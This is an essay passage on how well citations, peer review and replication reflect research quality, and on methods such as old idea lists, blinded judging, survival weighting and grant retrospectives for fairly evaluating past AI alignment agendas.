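Traag and Waltman suggest that agreement is higher for universities because errors in individual citation counts can cancel out. Suppose citations and merit have a correlation of 0.3 for single papers, a tenth of the variation in merit is between universities, and the other influences on citations vary independently from paper to paper. The correlation is then about 0.72 for averages over 100 papers per university, but only 0.35 for averages over five.

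Errors that papers share don't cancel out in an average. If a tenth of those other influences, such as prestige, affects all of a university's papers equally, the correlation for averages over 100 papers is 0.30, the same as for single papers.

Some of the agreement may also be circular, because the panels had citation data in some fields and may have known which papers were famous in others. An earlier analysis by the publisher Elsevier found correlations of only about 0.3 in physics and clinical medicine, probably because it covered all of each university's publications instead of just the submitted ones.

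Citation totals can look like a more reliable measure of quality than they are, because large departments have more highly cited publications and more four-star ones. In mathematics, the correlation between the two was 0.96 for departments' totals but 0.39 for their shares. Rankings of AI safety organisations by total citations have the same weakness.

### What happened to rejected manuscripts

Journal editors judge a paper before most people have had a chance to cite it, so citation counts can also be compared with their decisions. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. They counted later citations to the manuscripts that were published, in these journals or elsewhere.

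Editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and manuscripts with low reviewer scores also received fewer. But the journals rejected the 14 manuscripts that later became the most cited, 12 of them without review. Siler called this "shocking" in a news report quoted by Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014).

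The result is less damning than it sounds, because leading journals reject most of what they receive. If these journals had accepted 6% of manuscripts at random (an illustrative figure), they would have had about a 42% chance of rejecting all of the top 14. But if each of those 14 papers had even a 30% chance of acceptance, the chance of rejecting them all would have been less than 1%. So the editors probably had little ability to spot future classics, although they may have thought that some of the papers belonged in specialist journals.

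Quick decisions by one person may be part of the problem. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* reports that editors of the same journal agreed only modestly when they independently screened the same submissions. Siler and colleagues' results suggest that journals that try to raise their average quality may become more likely to reject unconventional or outstanding work.

Publication in a leading journal brings a paper more readers, so accepted papers would probably get more citations even if editors chose them at random. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reduces this problem by comparing rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that eventually published them. The rejected manuscripts received on average about 40% as many citations as the median paper in those journals.

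*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, a study of one journal on social simulation, supports the same conclusion. Papers that the journal rejected but other journals published averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the papers it accepted. More than half of the rejected papers appeared in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers, so the journal's prestige is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

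Williams's *The Benefits of Rejection*, however, describes a large survey in which papers resubmitted after a rejection received more citations. Revision may have improved those papers. Most of this evidence suggests that editors can recognise work that later readers will ignore, though editors and readers may share the same tastes.

### Reviewers' scores at NeurIPS

The evidence from machine learning, where much applied alignment research appears, is weaker. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited an experiment they ran as programme chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference. Two independent committees reviewed the same 166 submissions and disagreed about 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

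The NeurIPS 2021 chairs repeated the experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the review were rerun. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used review records from ICLR, another leading conference, to estimate the noise without duplicate reviews. Its simulation closely matched the 23% disagreement measured at NeurIPS in 2021. This supports the earlier findings about acceptance, but it doesn't show whether better papers later collect more citations.

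Cortes and Lawrence tested whether reviewers' quality scores for the 2014 papers predicted citations by looking up the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of about the same size. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

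Range restriction probably explains part of the difference, because the conference accepted only about a quarter of submissions. If scores followed a bell curve and the committee accepted every paper above a cut-off, the spread of scores would be about half as wide among accepted papers as among all submissions, and about three-quarters as wide among rejected papers. A correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would then correspond to about 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among the accepted ones.

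The observed 0.05 is lower, but both correlations are uncertain enough that chance could plausibly explain the remaining gap. This estimate is rough, because committees also discussed the papers and Cortes and Lawrence couldn't trace nearly half of the rejected ones. Still, the null result doesn't show that reviewers have no ability to predict citations among good papers. Combining the two groups wouldn't settle this, because acceptance itself probably brought some papers more citations.

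Noise in the scores also limits how closely citations could match them. The two committees' average scores for the same papers correlated at 0.55. Even if citations perfectly measured the quality that both committees were trying to judge, citations would correlate with one committee's scores at only about 0.74, the square root of 0.55. The estimate of 0.29 for all submissions is far below that, so noise in the scores can't fully explain the weak correlation.

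Reviewers also rated their confidence in their own reviews, and these ratings predicted the accepted papers' citations better than the quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which later readers also find easier to cite. If so, citations partly reflect clarity, which is a virtue, and so put early, half-formed ideas at a disadvantage.

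### Findings that failed to replicate

When citations and reviewers disagree, either could be wrong. Traag and Waltman point out that deciding between them requires an independent measure of quality. Replication provides one for experiments by testing whether other researchers get the same result when they repeat the work.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals. Three large projects had repeated the papers' experiments. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded. When later authors cited the failed papers, only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure.

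Before the replications, experts bet on the outcomes in prediction markets, and their bets were a good guide to which studies would succeed. Yet the papers they doubted had more citations, so their private doubts had not reduced the attention those papers received. This seriously weakens the case for trusting attention.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results. In that case, Berkson's paradox could explain why interest and reliability seem negatively correlated among published papers. They didn't observe rejected manuscripts, so they can't rule out that explanation.

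The gap also depends on which papers one includes. It was small and not statistically significant in the psychology project alone, and *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* likewise reports that citations don't predict replicability in psychology. Treating citations as weak evidence of whether a published result will replicate is therefore safer than treating a high count as a warning sign.

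Researchers do seem to respond to failed replications, but slowly. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in citations after the failures became public. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 psychology papers and estimated an average decline of 14% over 14 years. With a decline of that size, a discredited paper would still keep most of the citations it would otherwise have received.

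### Why people stop working on an idea

Abandonment is better evidence of low value if researchers usually stop because an idea has failed. *The Rocky Road to Rejection Resilience* gives an unusually complete account of one publishing record. Journals rejected 47 manuscripts between 2019 and 2023, and nine went no further. For six of those nine, reviewers had found gaps or flaws in the methods that couldn't be fixed. Other reasons were the lack of a suitable journal and outdated data.

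Most abandoned manuscripts in that record had a serious weakness. But it is only one record, and it covers finished manuscripts rather than research agendas. Poor quality probably doesn't explain why social scientists left so many null results unwritten.

Alignment researchers have seldom published their reasons for stopping work on an idea. Two of the clearest cases where they did are Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders and MIRI's move away from the research directions it began in 2017. Both support the view that researchers drop ideas on their merits.

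Other changes had more to do with people and institutions. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. Later that year, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* noted that the company had also lost Lilian Weng, its vice-president for safety systems, and John Schulman, its head of alignment science. The reviewers had heard little about OpenAI's Preparedness team since Aleksander Mądry left it. These departures may have interrupted good research as easily as bad, though the review doesn't identify any projects that ended because of them.

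Sometimes researchers stop only part of an agenda. The same review describes the successors to shard theory as "more of an empirical ML agenda", so a decline in theoretical posts wouldn't mean that researchers had given up. Debate also couldn't be tested until models could argue well enough.

The review's lists of inactive agendas rarely give reasons, so they can't show how many projects ended because a grant ran out. There are far too few documented cases to estimate how often alignment researchers abandon an idea because it is bad.

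The reason work on an idea stopped can be much more informative than the fact that it stopped. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 ideas were valuable, and a missing idea had about a 14% chance of being one of them. If a fair test rejected 10% of the valuable ideas and 60% of the others, an idea that failed it would have only a 4% chance of being valuable. But if an idea stopped because its only researcher took another job, and this happened equally often to valuable ideas and others, the chance would still be 20%.

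### Where citations help most

A correlation of 0.3 between citations and merit can be useful for choosing what to read. Suppose someone has time for 20 of 200 papers, and the best 40 are worth reading. A random choice would include about four of those 40, while the 20 most cited papers would include about seven. Choosing by citations would still leave about 33 worthwhile papers unread, compared with 20 if the reader could measure merit perfectly.

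Citations are much less useful for ranking two particular papers. If citations and quality have a correlation of 0.3, a paper two standard deviations ahead of another in citations has only about a 67% chance of being the better one. Among papers that have already passed a demanding filter, the ranking can be almost useless. Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.05 between accepted papers' citations and their reviewer scores. At that level, the more cited of two accepted papers would have the higher score only about 52% of the time.

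Averages over large groups of papers are more reliable, provided the papers in a group don't share the same advantages. Comparing hundreds of papers from two university departments in the same field is therefore more reasonable than comparing two alignment agendas. Many agendas have only a few papers, often by the same people, and a fashionable topic can raise the citations of all of them. Comparing empirical work with theory is risky even with hundreds of papers, because academic indexes miss more of the theory.

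These results also can't simply be applied to karma or pingbacks, because the studies tested citations to academic papers. The nearest equivalents for karma compared it with later votes by members of the same forums.

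## Ways to judge past work without relying on what survived

To compare alignment agendas from 2018, researchers can start from a list made that year instead of from what people cite today. In a medical cohort study, researchers similarly enrol a group of patients on a certain date and record what happens to all of them, including those who die. A cohort study of ideas would include ideas that nobody has mentioned for years.

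### Starting from an old list

One suitable list is *AGI Safety Literature Review*, in which Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter collected the safety problems and proposed solutions they knew of in May 2018. A researcher would set rules for what counts as a separate proposal and copy every proposal into a table before looking up what became of any of them. Otherwise, they might exclude a proposal that led to nothing as too vague to count.

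The researcher next has to record what happened to each entry. "Alive" and "dead" aren't enough, since people may have finished the work, renamed it, absorbed it into ordinary practice or taken it private. Searching for the original name misses many of these cases, so the researcher also has to follow the people and the underlying concept. For example, in April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety and other work on the long-term future, gave $50,000 to Ought, a nonprofit trying to put alignment ideas to practical use. In 2023 Ought moved its main product, the research assistant Elicit, into a separate company. Someone who searched only for recent work by Ought could wrongly conclude that the project had ended.

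Tracing an idea through its inventor's later work can mislead, because that work may have little to do with the idea. A researcher can reduce this risk by writing down beforehand which feature of the idea later work must keep. For debate, this might be an opponent, which would rule out most work on reading a single model's reasoning. If the researcher can't find out what happened to an idea, it stays in the table as "unknown".

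Every list of past work has gaps. Everitt, Lea and Hutter could include only written-up ideas that they had come across. Grant records preserve little-known work better, because the funder writes them before anyone knows how the work will turn out. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grantees, who received $875,150 in total, and gives reasons for the grants. But these records leave out rejected applicants, company researchers and anyone else who worked without a grant.

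The reasons given for grants also vary in quality. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), the manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote its summary. The explanations in Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund*, which covers November 2019, are short because the managers had too little time.

The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database is another list made at a known date. Riedel and Deibel's first version, from December 2020, has about 360 formal items and about 570 older or less formal ones, though the second group is incomplete. A researcher should use a copy saved at the time, because one of the makers, in a discussion with a commenter, expected the next year's review to drop some papers whose motivation was too near-term. A list compiled much later is a poor substitute. For example, Corm is certain that *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* misses some papers, especially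 from 2020 and 2021.

Comparing two independent lists of ideas gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose one list has 60 ideas, the other has 50, and 30 appear on both. The first list includes 30 of the second's 50 ideas, or 60%. If it also includes 60% of all ideas, there are 100 in total, and 20 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. With ideas, the estimate will probably be too low, because well-known ideas tend to get onto both lists and inflate the overlap.

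### Hiding fame from the judges

Finally, the people who judge how good each idea was shouldn't see its citation count or karma, because seeing low citation counts made researchers in an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues rate papers lower. The judges shouldn't see authors or titles either. An assistant who hasn't looked up the counts could rewrite each proposal as a one-page summary in a standard format.

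Many alignment researchers would still recognise debate from such a summary. Judges can say which ideas they recognised, and the researcher can compare ratings of each idea from judges who recognised it and judges who didn't. If famous ideas get higher ratings only from people who recognise them, reputation probably explains much of the difference. Judges from neighbouring fields would recognise fewer ideas, but they might also miss what was original about them. A short summary can also make a subtle argument look ordinary.

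The AI safety field has some experience with blinding. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* describes a partially blinded review of applicants to the training programme in 2026. An unknown applicant's identity is much easier to hide than a well-known paper's.

A proposal could be promising at the time but not prove useful later, so judges should assess the two separately. To decide whether an idea was promising in 2018, they should see only what people knew then, so that hindsight doesn't affect their judgment. To decide whether it proved useful, they need a record of later experiments and applications that leaves out citation counts.

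### Two attempts to grade old grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the closest thing to a cohort study in this area. Sempere looked up the recipients of two rounds of grants at least two years later, including projects he had never heard of. Not all of them worked on AI safety. One grant supported Robert Miles's videos about alignment, while another supported a community centre in Moscow.

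| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, but in his table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. The six grants with little information matter more than this discrepancy. The success rate is 48% if all six failed, 74% if all six succeeded, and 65% if they are left out.

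At first, Sempere was inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a number had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find. A retrospective based on search results would have counted those projects as failures or missed them.

The study has two limitations. Sempere did almost all of the judging alone, knowing who the grantees were, and he left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

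Using several judges doesn't guarantee reliable ratings. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers estimated the relative value of nine grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. They first used two methods, one comparing pairs of grants and the other comparing each grant with a reference grant in its category. In many cases, the two 90% ranges a researcher gave for the same grant didn't overlap.

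After an hour's discussion, the judges' ranges mostly overlapped. Sempere considers this weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure could also produce it. Some ranges were also so wide that overlap was easy, with one judge's range for one grant running from 0.1 to 1,000. The judges already knew Open Philanthropy's grants, and Sempere's briefing included some of his own opinions. Blinded judges who record their ratings before discussing them would provide better evidence.

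The whole exercise took about three to five hours per grant. At that rate, judging a hundred ideas would take 300 to 500 hours, though a blinded study would need more time to prepare the summaries.

### Letting survivors stand for missing ideas

Sometimes a researcher has only the surviving ideas but knows roughly how often each kind of work survived. Inverse-probability weighting uses these rates to estimate how many ideas there were at the start. If an idea had a chance *p* of surviving, the researcher counts it as 1/*p* ideas. It then adds 1/*p* to the total if it survives and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it adds

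*p* × 1/*p* = 1.

In the example of 50 empirical and 50 conceptual ideas, six valuable empirical ideas and one valuable conceptual idea survived, at survival rates of 60% and 10%. Dividing each count by its survival rate gives 6/0.6 = 10 and 1/0.1 = 10, so the two kinds of work produced the same number of valuable ideas.

The conceptual estimate is right on average, but luck can make it badly wrong in a single case. With ten valuable ideas that each have a 10% chance of surviving, there is about a 39% chance that exactly one survives and the estimate is right. There is a 35% chance that none survives, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 26% chance that two or more survive, which gives an estimate of at least 20.

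Weighting also fails if survival depends on value and the researcher can't measure that dependence. In the variation where 60% of valuable empirical ideas survived but only 20% of the others did, 14 of the 50 remained, six of them valuable. A researcher who knew only the overall survival rate of 28% would estimate 6/0.28, or about 21 valuable ideas, when there were ten. The estimated total would still be correct, at 14/0.28 = 50, so checking it wouldn't reveal the mistake. To avoid the error, the researcher would need a separate survival rate for valuable ideas, which they can't calculate without judging the missing ones.

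Weighting can't correct for a kind of work that left no survivors, because zero valuable ideas divided by any survival rate is still zero. Research that an organisation never makes public can't appear in a public sample, so no formula can recover it from that sample.

If a full list of the original ideas exists, it is safer to judge all the survivors and a random sample of the missing ideas. In the first example, 26 of 100 ideas survived, and ten of the 74 missing ideas were valuable. A random sample of 20 missing ideas would contain 2.7 valuable ones on average, and each would count as 3.7 ideas (74/20). Adding the ten valuable survivors gives an average estimate of 20 valuable ideas, with a standard deviation of about five. These weights are correct even if value affected which ideas survived, because the researcher chooses the sampling rate.

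Weighting can also make comparisons between funded and unfunded researchers fairer. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied applicants to three schemes run by Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. Of 2,030 applicants, 859 reached the final board and 408 won awards. Stavropoulou and Viney focused on those who reached the board and excluded 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won a similar award elsewhere.

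They estimated each person's chance *P* of winning from characteristics such as age, past publications and earlier funding. They then gave each winner a weight of 1 and each unsuccessful applicant a weight of *P*/(1 − *P*). An unsuccessful applicant with a 75% chance of winning therefore had a weight of 3, and one with a 20% chance had a weight of 0.25. This weighting made the unsuccessful group resemble the winners in the characteristics measured.

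Award winners later received more research income than unsuccessful applicants, but overall they didn't publish or get cited significantly more. Among women, winners' work was cited more. Stavropoulou and Viney note that their method assumes they measured everything relevant to winning, an assumption they can't test. One possible gap is the reviewers' scores, which were too incomplete to use. If the board picked better proposals among similar-looking applicants, some of the apparent benefit of an award could come from that choice.

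The study could also test the assumption that similar people had a real chance of either result, and it found good overlap between the two groups. Public grant lists aren't enough for the same kind of study in alignment, but funders could support one by giving researchers confidential access to records of rejected applications.

### Following everyone who took part

Training programmes have complete lists of participants, so their evaluations are a useful test of how much survey replies differ from the full group. AI Safety Camp brings newcomers together for short, mentored research projects. Holton and Yagudin, of Arb Research, received survey replies from 24 of the camp's roughly 249 participants, and four of the 24 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in starting their alignment research.

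Holton and Yagudin also traced the careers of 101 people from three camps, whether or not they had replied to the survey. Since the camp, 21 had published AI research for the first time, not counting their camp projects and follow-on work. Some of the 21 already had research experience in related fields, so Holton and Yagudin judged that only eight people (8% of the 101) had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Their final estimate was 5 to 10%, well below the survey figure.

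The tracking probably missed some people who do useful safety work without publishing. The camp's organisers commissioned the evaluation, and Yagudin is a former participant, although Holton investigated independently. Even so, tracking people who hadn't replied made the result less favourable to the camp.

MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes in 2024 and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment research. The share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing alignment research, to about 90%, if all of them were. It is probably somewhere between these extremes, but the survey alone isn't enough to narrow the range.

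A later survey allows a rough comparison with publication records. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, all six respondents from cohort 5.0 reported a publication since the programme. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found at least one publication for only 14 of 26 people from that cohort. Successful alumni may have been more likely to reply, or the records may be missing some work. For cohort 7.0, both sources put the share with a publication at 70%, so survey figures aren't always higher.

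Evaluators also need to report the outcomes people hoped for and didn't get. In a retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, MATS reports that 61% of scholars were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but 17% had not found a job by December. Most scholars had aimed to join a leading AI company, and MATS reports no clear case of one who succeeded. The 61% figure alone would make the programme look more successful than it was.

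### Making citations more informative

If citations are the only evidence, a researcher can at least compare papers of the same age. In MATS's publication records, the 6.0 cohort has an average of 33 citations and the 9.0 cohort has 2.2. The earlier cohort had about two years to publish and the later one had about six months, so the difference is weak evidence of which group did better work.

The field citation ratio used by Stavropoulou and Viney adjusts for age and subject by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. The result depends on how the field is defined. ETO's Research Almanac gives an average of 45 citations for AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, while its analysis of 2018 to 2023 gave 28. A paper with 45 citations is average by the first figure and about 60% above average by the second. Part of the gap may reflect the different years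 covered, which is another reason to compare papers from a single year.

Comparing papers within smaller subfields is fairer to theory, which academic indexes cover badly. But it also hides any real difference in quality between subfields, since the average score in each is 1. And in a subfield with only five papers, one famous paper can raise the average enough to make the other four look poor.

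Reading the citing passages gives better evidence of use than counting citations. A reader can sort the passages into passing mentions, uses of the method, tests of the claim and criticisms. For a paper with hundreds of citations, a random sample gives a rough answer. If six of 30 sampled passages use the method, the true share is probably between 8% and 39%. Two people should sort the passages separately, because the reason for a citation is often unclear. The same approach works for pingbacks, though it still misses uncredited uses.

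### Asking before the start and after the end

Forecasts written at the start of a project prevent people from later claiming they always knew how it would turn out. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* reports that staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016. Most concern practical milestones, but some are closer to judgements of merit, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

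Prieto (2022) reports in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that the staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022. Prieto measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The staff averaged 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Their probabilities were mostly reasonable on average but didn't separate successes from failures very well. Prieto notes that staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, so more careful forecasts might do better.

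The forecasts also have a survivorship problem. Of the 1,345 that were due, staff had marked only 743 as true or false. They had not yet scored 487, often because they were waiting to see whether to renew a grant, and had listed the other 115 as "not assessed". The person who made a forecast usually scored it too. An independent scorer with a fixed deadline would solve much of this at a modest cost. Most of the forecasts may also be too short-term for judging alignment ideas, since only 13% looked four or more years ahead.

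When a project ends, researchers could publish a short note on what they tried, why they stopped and what would make the idea worth trying again. This would show whether the idea failed a fair test or was dropped because the only person working on it left. If there is no note, an interview can provide some of this information. The organiser of the Moscow community centre answered Sempere's questions in detail and explained that the grant had kept the centre open until it could support itself. People may misremember their reasons or prefer a flattering version, so interviewers should compare their accounts with emails and reports from the time.

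Sempere kept most of his grant-by-grant assessments private because a bad public review could harm someone who had taken a sensible risk, especially if the review was wrong. He published the totals, which are enough to estimate a success rate but don't show other researchers which ideas failed or why.

### What complete records leave out

Even a complete record of ideas from 2018 would show only what happened with each idea, not what would have happened without it. If Holton and Yagudin traced every participant in a camp, they still would not know who would have become a safety researcher anyway, because the camp attracts people who are already interested. Rejected applicants offer a rough comparison for people and grants. A comparison is harder to find for an idea, though records of other groups working on the same problem can suggest how soon someone else would have had it.

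Sempere tried to estimate directly the counterfactual impact of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. He guessed that there was a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. In that case, he guessed, GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He reports that GovAI's work therefore reduces existential risk by about 0.08 percentage points, although his figures multiply to 0.16. When he replaced them with ranges, he got 0.52 percentage points.

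The most important guess is the improvement from 50% to 55%. Sempere based it mainly on the fact that Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, held a senior post at DeepMind. Better records could show what Dafoe did there, but the five-point estimate would still depend on what DeepMind would have done with someone else in the job.
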